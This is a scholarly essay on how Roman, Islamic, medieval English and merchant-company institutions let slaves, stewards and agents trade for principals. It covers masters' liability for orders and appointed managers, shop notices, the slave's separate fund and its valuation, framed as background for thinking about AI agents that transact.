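# How historical institutions let slaves, stewards and merchant agents transact within limits, and what carries over to AI agents

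## Why owners, lords and merchants let dependents handle money

People with property let others trade with it long before modern agency law existed. Roman masters put slaves in charge of shops, English lords left their manors to reeves, and merchants in Cairo, Genoa and London relied on agents in ports weeks or months away. In each case the owner had to settle how far the other person's power to spend or sell went, how much he could lose by it, how he would check the accounts and how he could end the arrangement. People who use AI agents, software systems that make payments and contracts for them, face the same questions. Here, the principal is the person whose money or goods are at stake. The dependent is someone under the principal's legal power, or in his service, who deals with outsiders on his account. The third party is the outsider who sells to, buys from or lends to the dependent.

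If a supplier in a Roman town sold oil on credit for 1,000 sesterces to a slave who ran a shop, and the slave did not pay when the debt fell due, the supplier could not sue him. A slave had no standing in a Roman court and owned nothing that a judgment could reach. How much the supplier could recover from the master depended on what the master had done or known beforehand.

Suppose a slave bought goods on credit for 1,000 sesterces. The jurist Gaius, who wrote in the second century AD, explained what the master would owe in the *Fourth Commentary*, the part of his textbook that deals with lawsuits. If the master had ordered the purchase or put the slave in charge of the shop, he owed the full 1,000. Gaius reasoned that someone who deals on a master's order relies on the master's credit, not the slave's. The master could owe less if the slave was trading with his peculium, a fund that the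 slave managed as his own although the master owned it. A master who knew of the trade had to divide the trading stock and its profits among the creditors in proportion to their claims, and he could count himself among them. If the stock was worth 800 sesterces, and the slave owed his master 600 besides the supplier's 1,000, the supplier would collect 500. A master who didn't know of the trade was still liable up to the value of the fund, and he owed in full whatever the slave had spent for his benefit, such as the price of grain for the household. Gaius remarked that no creditor who could prove an order or an appointment would be foolish enough to claim against the fund instead. A supplier therefore had good reason to find out, before he delivered, which of these rules applied.

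### Three parties, and what they cannot see

This sale involves three relationships. The first is between master and slave, and consists of permission, limits, accounts and any reward or punishment that follows. The second is between the slave and the supplier, who have agreed on a sale of oil. The third is between the supplier and the master, who may never have met, though the supplier is relying on the master's property for payment.

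*Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) explains that under the older Roman civil law, a contract bound only the people who made it, so a master owed nothing on a bargain his slave had struck. Yet whatever the slave acquired automatically became the master's. A supplier who sold oil to a slave on credit could not enforce the debt in court, even though the master now owned the oil. Pelloso argues that nobody would have dealt with a slave on those terms, and in the middle or late Republic the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, began to create the suits that Gaius later described.

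A right to sue settles who pays, but the master still does not know what goes on in the shop. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, separated two forms of this problem. One is hidden action, in which the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the result depends partly on the agent's conduct and partly on chance. If the result depended on conduct alone, the principal could work out from the takings what the agent had done. After a poor month, the master of the oil shop cannot tell whether the slave was idle, the slave pocketed some of the money, or oil was plentiful that month.

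With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may watch the agent act and still be unable to judge the act. A master who stands at the counter while his slave sells oil cheaply does not know whether the slave has heard that three oil ships are due the next morning. Economists often call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Arrow thought those terms, which come from insurance, fitted only special cases, and the plainer names are easier to apply to a shop or a manor.

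The supplier also lacks information. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, point out that a debtor may know better than his creditor whether he can repay (hidden information) and what he is doing to be able to repay (hidden action). As a result, people pass up profitable deals or spend money on monitoring. In their account, these problems help explain why slave-run businesses in Rome seem to have stayed small or medium-sized, because owners found it hard to control a larger staff and lenders were reluctant to lend.

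The economic theory needs some care when the agent is a slave. In Arrow's basic model, the principal steers the agent by setting in advance how the agent's fee will vary with the results the principal can observe. Arrow conceded that real arrangements also rely on reputation, professional ethics and the threat of dismissal, which the models of his day mostly left out. A slave owner could also use means such as physical force and the promise of freedom, and the slave had never agreed to take the job.

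### Why principals used them anyway

Part of the reason was the law of persons. A slave could not own property, and nobody could sue him. A Roman son was in a similar position while his father lived and kept him under his power. Pelloso gives the example of a consul, the highest magistrate of the Republic, who could own nothing and sue nobody while his father was alive. A creditor could sue a son and win, but could not enforce the judgment against him.

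This incapacity created the need for special rules, but it also made slaves and sons attractive as traders. Because everything they acquired passed straight to the head of the household, he could gain property and claims through them in a distant town without going there. If a free agent made the contract instead, the principal ordinarily could not sue the other party on it and had to sue his own agent. Few fathers had enough sons to staff a large business, so they turned to slaves.

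The other reason was that the principal could not be everywhere. Wooden tablets found at Murecine, near Pompeii, preserve part of the archive of the Sulpicii, a finance firm in the port of Puteoli, and Pelloso uses them to follow one loan. In the 30s AD a slave named Hesicus lent 10,000 sesterces to a grain dealer, Novius Eunus, while his master was away. A few days later he lent 3,000 more and took Alexandrian wheat as a pledge. Another slave then leased him the warehouse space where the wheat was stored. More than a year later, Hesicus took the dealer's promise to pay what remained.

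A principal could need such help even at home. Akyüz and Hacak (2025), in *İslâm Hukukunda Ticari Bir Figür Olarak Tacir Köle (el-Abdu'l-Me'zûn)*, a study of the slave whom Islamic law permitted to trade, cite the jurist al-Turi's explanation that a man may be too busy with other work to trade for himself. The English East India Company, by contrast, had its directors in London and its trade in Asia. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) describes company servants who traded for their employer and for themselves at the same time, so the directors had to worry about both sets of dealings.

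Distance and lack of time also explain the use of free agents, but legal incapacity does not. The institutions in the table below differ a good deal on this point.

| Institution | Date and place | Legal status | What they did for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman slaves and sons under power | Italy and the provinces. Most of the discussion concerns the second century BC to the second century AD. | The master owned the slave. The son was a free citizen, but stayed under his father's power until the father died or released him. | They ran shops, ships and lending businesses, either by appointment or with a peculium. |
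| Authorised slaves | Arabia before Islam, then the Islamic world. Detailed legal treatises begin in the eighth century. | The master owned the slave. Jurists of the Hanafi school held that permission to trade lifted a bar on a capacity he already had. Shafi'i jurists held that he acted as his master's delegate. | They bought, sold and took on debts in the market, often with capital from the master. |
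| Reeves, bailiffs and stewards | English manors, chiefly in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. | The reeve was usually an unfree tenant, bound to the manor but with a holding of his own. Bailiffs and stewards were usually free men who served for pay. | The reeve and the bailiff ran one manor and sold its produce. The steward supervised several manors. |
| Commenda and qirad agents | The qirad spread through the Islamic world from its first centuries. The commenda flourished in Italian ports from about the eleventh century. | Investor and agent were normally both free, and a contract joined them. | The agent traded the investor's capital, usually on a journey, for a share of the profit. |
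| Maghribi traders' agents | Jewish merchants around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. | The agents were free, and often merchants of the same standing as their principals. | They received, sold and bought goods for merchants in other ports. |
| Company factors | Overseas posts of the English chartered companies, from the early seventeenth century. | The factors were free employees under written contracts. | They bought and sold for the company, and many traded for themselves. |

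A Maghribi merchant might sell a friend's flax in one port while the friend sold goods for him in another. He had capital and a reputation to protect, and he could stop serving a principal who treated him badly. Historians dispute what kept such men honest. The reeve had much less freedom because his lord could make him serve, but he held land and had a recognised place in his village. The slave in the oil shop could not leave, and his master could sell him or take the fund away, whatever the accounts showed.

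Some slaves who managed money lived in comfort and held power over other slaves. A late first-century AD tablet from Roman London records that Vegetus, who was himself owned by one of the emperor's slaves, bought a slave girl called Fortunata. Roman jurists also treated it as normal for owners to put boys and girls in charge of shops.

Historians disagree about what such careers imply. Pelloso quotes Keith Bradley, a historian of Roman slavery, for the view that slaves were always at war with their owners, and replies that this cannot be wholly true, since no master would hand an enemy a shop or part of his wealth. This reply does not prove much. A slave whose owner can punish or sell him has reason to keep good books whether or not he accepts his position, and the surviving legal texts come from jurists, who did not ask slaves for their views.

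### What the sources can and cannot tell

The fullest evidence for Rome is the writing of those jurists. Most of it survives in the Digest, which the emperor Justinian had compiled in the sixth century from much older works. The jurists reasoned from cases, some real and others probably made up to test a rule. In one, a slave who managed an oil business at Arles had authority to borrow, and a lender could not prove that his loan was for the business. The case shows what a jurist thought the lender deserved and that readers would find the setting believable, but not how many owners in Arles traded this way.

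Pelloso makes the same reservation about the peculium. The law capped a master's liability at the value of the fund, but it does not follow that masters set up funds to get the cap, or that most business ran through them. Romanists have disagreed about this since the 1980s, when Andrea Di Porto argued that slaves with a peculium, some of them owned jointly by several masters, had served as a form of business organisation. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci list sceptics, some of whom doubt that anyone can say how widespread the practice was, while others believe that jointly owned slaves were more often workers than managers. The tablets of the Sulpicii are better evidence of practice because they record actual loans, with names and sums, but they come from one firm in one busy port. They show that a slave could manage a large loan for an absent master, but not whether a shopkeeper inland would have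 thought this normal.

Akyüz and Hacak conclude that merchants used authorised slaves very widely, partly because Hanafi jurists gave the subject so much space: some 300 pages in the modern edition of a single early work, al-Shaybani's *Asl*. This seems weak evidence of how common they were. A person who is both property and a party to contracts raises many hard questions, and jurists write at length about hard questions whether they are common or rare. Their other evidence is more useful. Al-Tahawi, who died in 933, included a special form for the authorised slave in a manual of legal documents, and scribes had little use for forms that no client wanted. Al-Sarakhsi and al-Kasani, jurists of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, wrote that permission to trade was a custom among merchants, which is testimony about practice, though it gives no numbers. Al-Sarakhsi's treatise also reports that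 al-Abbas, an uncle of the Prophet Muhammad, had twenty slaves who each traded with 10,000 dirhams, but this is more doubtful because the treatise was written more than four centuries after al-Abbas died.

The records for the other institutions are closer to daily business, but they also have gaps. English manorial account rolls list receipts and expenses year by year, but they survive best for large, well-run estates. They show what a reeve declared and what the auditors accepted, which may differ from what he sold. Most of what is known about the Maghribi traders comes from letters that ended up in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. Merchants wrote them to give instructions, report prices and complain, so quarrels produced more letters than smooth sales did. Often only one side of the exchange survives.

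The chartered companies kept far larger archives than any Roman master could have. The *East India Company Factory Records*, a microfilm series from the British Library, reproduces papers on how agents and factors set up trading posts, which the company called factories. Some records are missing. FIBIS, a family-history society for British India, has an index of the people who gave the company bonds between 1607 and 1770, but the bonds themselves disappeared long ago. Hidden action leaves a deeper gap. The directors could file only what their factors reported or somebody else discovered, so the most successful frauds are the least likely to be in the archive.

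## Orders and appointments that bound the principal in full

A master who had ordered a purchase, or had put his slave in charge of the shop, owed the supplier the whole price. A merchant who dealt with a ship's captain had a similar claim against whoever had appointed the captain. The praetor's edict provided a separate action for each case. The jurists' comments on these actions survive in two books of the Digest, which Scott translated into English (*D14 Scott* and *D15 Scott*).

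Suárez Blázquez, in *Acciones del comercio y de la empresa*, argues that these rules let an owner decide how much of his property to put at risk in trade. This fits direct orders well, since a master who gave no order owed nothing on that ground. It fits shops and ships less well, because the jurists also considered what an outsider could have known. An owner could therefore owe the full price on a contract he had told his manager not to make.

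### A direct order

Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, explained that an order needed no special form. The master could give it in front of witnesses, by letter, by word of mouth or through a messenger, for one contract or for many. In Ulpian's example of a general order, the master tells someone to do whatever business he likes with the slave Stichus "at my risk". Such an order covered every deal the master had not specifically ruled out. A master was also liable if he signed the slave's written contract or approved the deal afterwards. He could withdraw an order only before the debt arose.

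So the creditor had to prove what the master had said, written or signed, and that the contract stayed within that authority. Ulpian held that a master who authorised a loan to his slave at six per cent was liable only on those terms. If the slave borrowed 1,000 sesterces and agreed to pay twelve per cent, the lender could claim only 60 sesterces a year in interest from the master. If the slave also pledged some of the master's land without permission, the pledge had no effect.

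A master's guarantee of his slave's debt did not count as an order. Ulpian followed an older jurist, Marcellus, who reasoned that the master was acting as any outsider might. The creditor could sue the master on the guarantee, but if it turned out to be worthless, the creditor could not use the action for an order instead. If the master borrowed the money himself and merely asked the lender to hand it to the slave, the lender could sue him on the loan but not on an order.

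If a man told a supplier to deal with somebody else's slave and later bought the slave, the purchase did not make him liable under this action. If a slave had two owners and only one gave the order, only that owner owed the debt. If both gave it, the creditor could sue either for the whole amount.

### Appointment to a shop or business

An order works well for a single large purchase, or for a lender who already knows the master. A customer in a shop has no letter from the owner and is unlikely to ask for one, so the praetor created the action on the appointed manager, or *institor*. The manager did not need premises. Ulpian included people who bought grain, lent money, farmed land, drove mules or sold clothes from door to door, provided that the owner had given them that job. A manager could be a man or a woman, free or a slave, even somebody else's slave. Contracts made by a child manager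 also bound the owner, since Ulpian thought that an owner who appointed a child had only himself to blame.

The creditor had to prove the appointment and show that his contract belonged to the job. If the owner had appointed a slave only to sell goods, someone who sold goods to that slave could not claim the full amount from the owner. But the jurists counted whatever normally went with the job as part of it. A manager who traded in oil could bind the owner by borrowing oil. If a buyer left a ring as a deposit and the manager failed to return it, the owner was liable unless he had told the manager to sell only for cash. Labeo, who wrote in the time of Augustus, considered a baker's slave who sold bread at a regular spot, took money in advance for daily deliveries and then stopped delivering. Labeo held the baker liable if the baker had let the slave take payment in this way.

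*Callistus' Case* (Zwalve, 2002) discusses a harder example, in which a master had put a slave in charge of lending money on security. The slave took up other financial business, ran up debts and fled with the cash. The official who first heard the case found the master liable. On appeal, the lawyers on the imperial council disagreed because the master had authorised only loans, but the emperor Septimius Severus upheld the judgment. Zwalve argues that the master could not plead that the slave lacked authority, because he had let the slave carry on for a considerable time. On this view, an owner could widen a manager's appointment by doing nothing when the manager exceeded it.

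Creditors could not safely count on this result. Papinian, a jurist of the same period, held that a slave appointed only to lend money at interest did not bind his master in full by taking on a debt as surety. Paul, another jurist of the time, also excluded the ordinary farm steward, whose job was to gather produce, not to trade. If the owner had also appointed the steward to sell goods, Paul thought it fair to allow a similar action.

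### Command of a ship

Ulpian thought that people who dealt with ships needed protection even more than a shop's customers did, because a customer can usually find out who a shopkeeper is before making a contract, while someone who supplies a ship in port often has no time to ask about the captain and nobody to ask. The ship's operator was liable, meaning whoever received the ship's takings, whether he owned or leased it.

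The creditor had to show that he had dealt with the captain and that the contract concerned the captain's job, such as carrying goods, buying supplies, repairing the ship or paying the crew. A contract with an ordinary sailor did not bind the operator, but one with a substitute appointed by the captain did, even if the operator had expressly forbidden that person to take command. Ulpian justified this rule by the interests of those who use ships. If the operator was a slave or a son under his father's power, the head of the household was liable in full if he had consented to the venture, but not if he merely knew of it.

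Loans caused the most trouble, because a captain can spend borrowed money on anything. Africanus, a second-century jurist, discussed a captain named Stichus who had borrowed money and said that it was for repairs. Africanus held that the lender did not have to prove that Stichus had spent it on the ship, since this would have forced the lender to manage the repairs himself. It was enough that the ship needed repairs when he made the loan. If he lent much more than the repairs required, however, he could not recover the whole sum from the operator. The lender also had to take some care about where he made the loan. Africanus gave the example of someone who lent money for a sail on an island where no sail could be had.

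A lender who had taken this care could recover even if the captain later changed his mind and kept the money. Ofilius, a jurist of the late Republic, said the operator could only blame himself for appointing such a person. The lender could not recover if the captain had meant to cheat from the start and had never said the loan was for the ship. This seems a sensible way to divide the risk, because a lender could look at the hull and ask what timber cost, while the operator had chosen the captain and was better able to judge his honesty.

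Africanus applied nearly the same rule to shop managers. A lender had to know that the shop needed the goods, but he did not have to check how the money was spent. The lender at Arles failed on this point because he could not prove that his loan was for the oil business. The jurist Julian still allowed him an action by analogy, because the owner had also authorised the slave to borrow.

An operator could limit the captain's job, for example by letting him collect freight but not hire out the ship, or carry passengers but not goods. If the operator had appointed him to carry vegetables or hemp and he took on a load of marble, the operator owed nothing on the contract. The operator could also appoint two captains who had to act together, and Ulpian thought that a merchant who dealt with only one of them had himself to blame.

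This is hard on the merchant unless he could have found out about the restriction. Petrucci (2021) notes in *Organizzazione ed esercizio delle attività economiche nell'esperienza giuridica romana* that no source explains how operators announced such limits. Some historians suggest that the captain kept a document on board stating them. Petrucci infers that operators had to publicize the limits in some way, and that an operator who failed to do so was liable in full even when the captain had exceeded his instructions. The evidence for shops is much better.

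### Notices that customers could read

The owner of a shop could require customers to give a pledge or deal through a particular person. He could also appoint several managers who had to act together, or forbid business with an individual or a whole class of merchants. Ulpian thought it entirely fair to hold outsiders to such terms. But if an owner kept changing his mind about who could deal with the manager, everyone who had done so could sue the owner in full, because people who make contracts should not be deceived. If an owner forbade all contracts, Ulpian considered the person he had appointed a custodian rather than a manager, with no power to sell even the cheapest thing in the shop.

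Suppose an owner lets a slave buy and sell oil but forbids him to borrow. The slave then borrows 1,000 sesterces to pay for a delivery the shop needs. If the owner has told nobody but the slave, the lender can probably recover the full 1,000. There is some doubt because Ulpian also remarked that a loan to a manager who buys goods binds the owner "unless he was forbidden to borrow", without adding that the ban must be public. Petrucci treats publicity as a general requirement, so an owner cannot rely on a limit that customers had no chance to discover. This seems the better reading, since Ulpian would otherwise have had little reason to describe the notice in such detail.

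If the owner had put up a valid notice before the slave borrowed the money, the lender could not sue on the appointment, even if he could not read or had not seen the notice. To be valid, the notice had to be in a conspicuous place in front of the shop, in letters plain enough to read from the ground. Ulpian said that whether it should be in Greek or Latin depended on the place, so that nobody could plead ignorance of the language. A Latin notice would therefore fail in a street where customers read only Greek.

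A lender who could not claim in full might still recover something. Petrucci cites a case in which Paul considered a shop notice that forbade business with a slave called Januarius. The notice ruled out a claim in full, but the lender could still claim up to the value of the slave's fund. If the fund in the oil shop was worth 300 sesterces, the lender could collect 300. Paul also discussed an owner who had personally warned a lender not to lend to his manager. The warning gave the owner a defence, but he still had to give up whatever he had gained from the loan, because it would be dishonest to profit from another person's loss. If the loan left the owner of the oil shop 700 sesterces better off, the lender could claim 700.

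The notice also had to stay up and legible. If rain had washed out the letters, or a passer-by had taken the notice down, the lender could claim the full 1,000. The same applied if the slave had removed it himself to deceive the lender, unless the lender had taken part in the fraud. An owner who relied on a notice therefore had to keep checking it.

These are jurists' rules, and there is little evidence of how owners applied them. A notice from Pompeii lists shops, apartments and a house to let from mid-July in a block that belonged to Gnaeus Alleius Nigidius Maius, and names his slave Primus as the person prospective tenants should see. The historian Maria Antonietta Ligios has suggested that the notice announced Primus's appointment and its limits, and Petrucci finds this plausible. But the notice gives neither the rent nor the length of the leases, and it could just as well be an advertisement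 with a contact name.

In a tablet of AD 48 from the archive of the Sulpicii, the finance firm at Puteoli, Gaius Julius Prudens takes responsibility for whatever Gaius Sulpicius Cinnamus, or certain people connected with him, might lend to Prudens' freedman Suavis or his slave Hyginus. Most scholars have read this as a mandate, a contract in which one person asks another to do something for him. The legal historian Éva Jakab reads it as the appointment of two managers, and Petrucci agrees, with some reservations. Petrucci argues that an owner's order would not explain the document, because Suavis was no longer a slave and Prudens could not give orders of that kind about him. There is no sign of a public notice, but the tablet could be a private copy of one. Prudens also made Cinnamus a formal promise to pay, on which Cinnamus could sue directly, apparently because Cinnamus did not want to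 depend on proving an appointment.

### The answer to Callistus

Creditors could still be unsure where they stood long after the jurists had worked out these rules. In 222 a man named Callistus wrote to the emperor Alexander Severus about a contract with a slave. The imperial chancery replied on 29 April, in an answer called a rescript, that owners were liable on their slaves' contracts only up to the value of the fund. But a creditor could undoubtedly sue for everything that had gone to the owner's benefit. He could also sue in full if he had contracted with a manager on the business for which the owner had appointed that manager.

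In Zwalve's reconstruction, Callistus wanted the owner to pay the whole debt, and the owner replied that he owed no more than the amount in the slave's fund. Zwalve reads the case as a question about limited liability, much like whether shareholders must pay a modern company's debts. In his reading, the chancery accepted the owner's general rule and told Callistus what he would have to prove to recover the whole debt.

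Only the chancery's answer survives, so Zwalve had to infer the owner's argument, though the inference is a natural one. The chancery did not discuss a direct order, perhaps because Callistus had none to show. It also did not decide who should win, so Callistus still had to prove the facts. Zwalve thinks it was difficult to prove how much an owner had gained beyond the value of the fund. A lender with a signed order or a clear appointment had a much easier case.

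### Permission to trade in Islamic law

Muslim jurists also asked what a master had allowed, but they disagreed about what his permission did. Most Hanafis held that a person's ability to make contracts came from his reason and speech, so slavery did not destroy it. The master's right of ownership prevented the slave from using it. Akyüz and Hacak quote al-Sarakhsi's explanation that permission removes this obstacle and lets the slave use a capacity he already had. An authorised slave therefore traded for himself. He could hire workers, including free people, sue or be sued over his business, and even sell goods to his own master at a fair price. He needed further consent to lend money or pledge his trading capital, and permission to trade gave him no power over matters of family law.

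Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists treated permission as close to agency, and so did Zufar, an early Hanafi who disagreed with most of his school. Al-Shafi'i held that permission left the bar on the slave in place and that the slave acted on his master's behalf, like a commercial agent. Shafi'i jurists therefore did not let the slave trade with his master. They also held that a master could not validly give permission to a wasteful slave, whereas Ulpian would have left a Roman owner to bear the loss from a bad choice. Maliki jurists were closer to the Hanafis on some points, including the view that permission was general.

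The Shafi'is treated the slave as the master's agent, but they did not require the master to pay the slave's debts in full, as a Roman owner had to for an appointed manager. Akyüz and Hacak explain that creditors could claim against the trading goods and the slave's earnings, and that any remaining debt stayed with the slave until he became free. The Hanafis also protected the master's other property, but they let creditors have the slave himself sold.

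The two theories led to different answers when a master gave permission for one trade only. Suppose he allowed his slave to deal in cloth, and the slave bought grain on credit. The standard Hanafi view was that permission for cloth extended to grain. Once the master had lifted the bar on trading, the slave was using his own capacity, and the master could not lift the bar for some goods and keep it for others. Zufar and the Shafi'is confined the slave to cloth, because they saw him as a delegate who had only the powers his master gave him. The Hanafi rule helped the grain seller, who did not need to find out which goods the master had permitted. The master could lose at most the trading capital and the slave, whereas a Roman owner who appointed a manager put all his property at risk, and so had more need to restrict what the manager could do.

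Since permission covered so much, it was important to know when a master had given it. He could do so without mentioning trade. If he required his slave to pay him a regular sum, jurists took him to have permitted trade, because the slave could not otherwise earn the money. Akyüz and Hacak explain that sending a slave to buy bread, water or clothes was an errand, not permission to trade, because the master was using the slave's services for one purchase to supply a need rather than make a profit. If an errand had counted as permission, the slave could, on the Hanafi view, have run up debts in any trade, and creditors could then have had him sold to pay them.

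## The Roman slave's separate fund and the cap on the master's debt

A Roman master who had given no order and appointed no manager could still owe his slave's creditors up to the value of the slave's separate fund, the peculium. Creditors could sue for this amount by the action on the peculium, even after a notice like the one about Januarius. The action also covered the debts of slave women, such as weavers, and of sons and daughters under their father's power.

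A creditor therefore needed to know what belonged to the fund and how a judge would value it. Most of the evidence comes from 58 excerpts in one title of the Digest. Scott (1932) translated them into English in *The Digest or Pandects*, with at least one serious error.

### How a fund came to exist

Tubero, a jurist of the late Republic, defined a peculium as what a slave kept, with his master's permission, in an account separate from the master's, less anything the slave owed him. Pomponius, who wrote in the second century, thought the master's accounts mattered more than the slave's. The master could enlarge, reduce or take back the fund, so a judge had to ask what the master had set apart from his own property.

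The master's permission could be tacit. Some jurists thought he had to grant the fund, but Ulpian thought it enough that he did not take it away. Scott translates this as "cannot be taken away", which is nearly the opposite. The historian Jean-Jacques Aubert prints the Latin in his chapter of *New Frontiers* (du Plessis, 2013), and it requires only that the master has left the fund alone. Even the slave of an insane owner could have a fund if nobody had forbidden it. The master needed only a rough idea of what the fund contained. Things the slave had acquired without the master's knowledge counted if the master would have let the slave keep them, but things the slave had stolen from the master did not.

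Many funds probably began small. Florentinus, another jurist, mentioned a slave's savings from living frugally and gifts people had given him for his services. The legal historian Richard Gamauf, in a chapter of *The Position of Roman Slaves* (Schermaier, 2023), connects the fund with an older practice on farms. Varro, who wrote on agriculture in the first century BC, advised owners to let slaves graze a few animals of their own, so that they would live more comfortably and work harder. Gamauf points out that this also saved the owner money, because the slaves produced some of their own food, ideally in their spare time. On this view, slaves had such property long before the praetor created a legal action concerning it. Outsiders had no reason to care what it was worth until slaves began to buy from them on credit.

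A master who wanted to add some of his own property to the fund had to hand it over, or treat it as handed over if the slave already had it. A promise to put another 2,000 sesterces into the oil shop added nothing until the slave received the money. Pomponius held that a fund grew through actual dealings, not words, so a debt to the slave that the master wrote in his accounts had no effect unless he had borrowed from the slave or owed him something for another real reason. This could hurt a supplier who had seen the entry and given credit because of it. However, a master could increase the fund's value simply by deciding to cancel a debt that the slave owed him.

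### What it could hold

Ulpian allowed the fund to include property of every kind, such as land, goods, debts owed by customers, an inheritance, a legacy, or compensation due from a thief. Clothes belonged to the fund if the master had given them to the slave for good, but not if the slave wore them only to wait at table. Marcian, a jurist of the early third century, reported an older rule that excluded tunics and other things a master had to provide.

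A slave could also hold things that were not part of his fund. Africanus discussed a case in which a man left ten gold pieces for safekeeping with a son under his father's power. The money still belonged to the depositor, so no creditor could count it as part of the son's fund, and the depositor had to sue for the coins themselves. Gamauf notes that the same was true of things a master had only lent or leased to his slave. A supplier who saw a slave with a full cash box and a team of oxen could not assume that either would help to pay him.

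The fund could include other slaves, called *vicarii*, or sub-slaves. The master legally owned them, but the household's accounts counted them among the slave's assets, and they could have funds of their own. Labeo objected that Tubero's definition left out the sub-slaves' funds. Celsus, a jurist of Hadrian's time, replied that a master who allowed a slave a fund thereby allowed the sub-slave one too.

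Gamauf describes chains in which a sub-slave had a sub-slave of his own, who might have another. In theory, the master could deal only with the slave at the top and not know how many people he owned. A loss caused by a sub-slave reduced the fund of the slave above him, who therefore had a reason to choose and train his subordinates carefully. Making some slaves answer for others saved the master the work of supervision.

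Sub-slaves also complicated the accounts. Africanus imagined a slave, Stichus, whose fund included a sub-slave, Pamphilus, who was worth ten gold pieces and owed the master five. A creditor of Stichus could count Pamphilus at the full ten. The master could recover the five only from Pamphilus's own fund, and if Pamphilus had no fund, the master bore the loss. But if Stichus owed the master money, the master could also take it from Pamphilus's fund, because everything Pamphilus had was part of what Stichus had.

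Jurists counted the children of enslaved women as an increase in the fund, or peculium, along with crops and young animals. When a slave held in the fund died, the fund lost value. The jurist Papirius Fronto compared a peculium to a human being because it was born, grew, declined and died.

### Permission to dispose of the fund

Aubert explains that a slave with a fund needed the master's permission to dispose of what was in it, because a sale or payment might leave the master worse off. The master could permit each transaction separately or grant a general permission called free administration. Ulpian held that the master had to grant free administration expressly, although he could allow the fund itself by doing nothing. Paul explained that a master who granted free administration was treated as permitting in general whatever he would have permitted case by case. Modern scholars debate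 whether the jurists of Ulpian's time already made this distinction so clearly or Justinian's compilers sharpened it.

A slave with free administration of the fund could sell a mule from it, and the buyer became the mule's owner. If the slave lacked free administration, the buyer could not be sure of keeping the mule unless the master had agreed to the sale. Gamauf suspects that slaves could sell cheap goods, or goods they had acquired themselves, without special permission, but he says that for Rome this is only an assumption. The assumption is reasonable, because a slave who had to ask before selling each jar of oil would have been of little use as a shopkeeper.

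Even free administration did not let a slave give things away, and it ended if he ran away, if someone stole him, or if nobody knew whether he was alive. A buyer who dealt with a slave far from home could not easily have checked any of this.

Someone who sold to the slave on credit, say a mule for 400 sesterces, could claim up to the value of the fund if the slave failed to pay, whether or not the slave had free administration. By Gamauf's account, the seller had to prove that he had dealt with a slave in the defendant's power, that the deal would have given him a valid claim against a free person, and that there was enough in the fund when judgment was given. He did not have to prove that the master had known of or approved the deal.

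### Debts that did not count

Some promises did not bind the master even up to the value of the fund. The main example was a slave's guarantee of a stranger's debt. Ulpian asked why the slave had given it. Sabinus, a first-century jurist, held that the lender could sue the master only if the guarantee concerned the master's business or property in the fund.

If the slave in the oil shop guaranteed a friend's debt of 2,000 sesterces as a favor and the friend did not pay, the lender could claim nothing from the slave's master. If the slave had instead guaranteed a carter's debt to make sure the carter delivered oil to the shop, the lender would have had a much better case.

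Julian applied the same test when a slave asked someone to pay a third person. The payer could recover the money, up to the value of the fund, if it went to the slave's own creditor, but not if the slave was only helping somebody else with a debt.

The jurists say little about this rule's purpose, but it protected both the master's property and the shop's suppliers. A guarantee for a friend, like a gift, brings nothing into the fund and can empty it, and a slave had no power to make gifts. Without the rule, the friend's lender might have obtained judgment before the suppliers did and taken the money they were counting on.

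Sabinus and Cassius, another first-century jurist, treated sons differently, holding a father liable up to the value of the fund on any guarantee his son had given, whatever the reason. The father was also liable up to that limit if his son agreed to arbitrate a dispute, whereas a slave's agreement to arbitrate did not bind his master. This was probably because a son could bind himself in law. Ulpian observed that anyone who contracted with a son had two debtors, the son for the whole amount and the father up to the value of the fund.

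### What the fund was worth

The judge worked out the value of the fund as follows:

value of the fund = assets + what the master owed the slave − what the slave owed the master and others in his power

The slave's debts to outsiders did not reduce this figure, since those were the debts the fund had to pay. Ulpian admitted that strictly a slave could neither owe nor be owed anything, and that jurists who spoke of such debts were describing facts rather than legal obligations. They still decided what a slave owed his master by asking what a free man would have owed in his place.

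The master deducted what the slave owed him from the fund before any outside creditor received anything. Ulpian justified this by presuming that the master had already proceeded against his own slave, ahead of the other creditors. Servius, a contemporary of Cicero, also allowed the master to deduct debts the slave owed to anyone in the master's power, such as his son or another of his slaves. Ulpian added debts owed to a child under the master's guardianship. Aubert counts fourteen excerpts on deductions in the Digest title on the slave's fund, about a quarter of the total.

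Many of the rules concern what the master could deduct from the slave's fund. If the slave had stolen from him, he could deduct the loss but not the penalty an outside thief would have owed. If the slave had collected money from one of the master's debtors without authority, the master could deduct it only if he accepted the payment as valid. If a slave wounded himself, Ulpian did not let the master deduct the fall in his value, because even slaves had a natural right to harm their own bodies. The master could deduct the cost of treating the wound, but not the cost of treating an illness, since he was then only looking after his own property.

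If a fellow slave damaged something in the slave's fund, the compensation counted as an asset of the fund, but if the master damaged or stole something in it, he owed the fund nothing. However, the judge added back anything the master had removed to cheat the creditors.

Suppose the fund in the oil shop looks like this on the day of judgment:

| Item | Sesterces |
|---|---|
| Cash | 3,000 |
| Stock | 5,000 |
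| Debts owed by customers | 1,000 |
| Debt owed by the master | 500 |
| Debt owed to the master | −2,500 |
| **Value of the fund** | **7,000** |

The slave owes one supplier 6,000 and another 4,000. Gaius held that the creditor who first obtained judgment came first, even if the other had started his suit earlier. If the supplier who is owed 6,000 gets judgment first, he collects all of it. When the other supplier's case is decided, the judge again starts from 9,500, then takes off the master's 2,500 and the 6,000 already paid. The second supplier receives 1,000 and is left 3,000 short. (A creditor who could show that the master knew of the trade could ask instead for the proportional division that Gaius described.)

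The second supplier might not receive his 1,000 in cash. Scaevola, a jurist of the later second century, held that a master did not have to pay the value of debts that outsiders owed to the slave, because suing them cost money and might fail. The master could instead transfer those claims to the creditor. The supplier might then have to collect small sums from the shop's customers himself.

The creditor could sue again for the 3,000 if the fund grew, but he could not make the master give security for that. Ulpian agreed with earlier jurists that a creditor could also start a suit while the fund was empty, as long as it held something when the judge decided.

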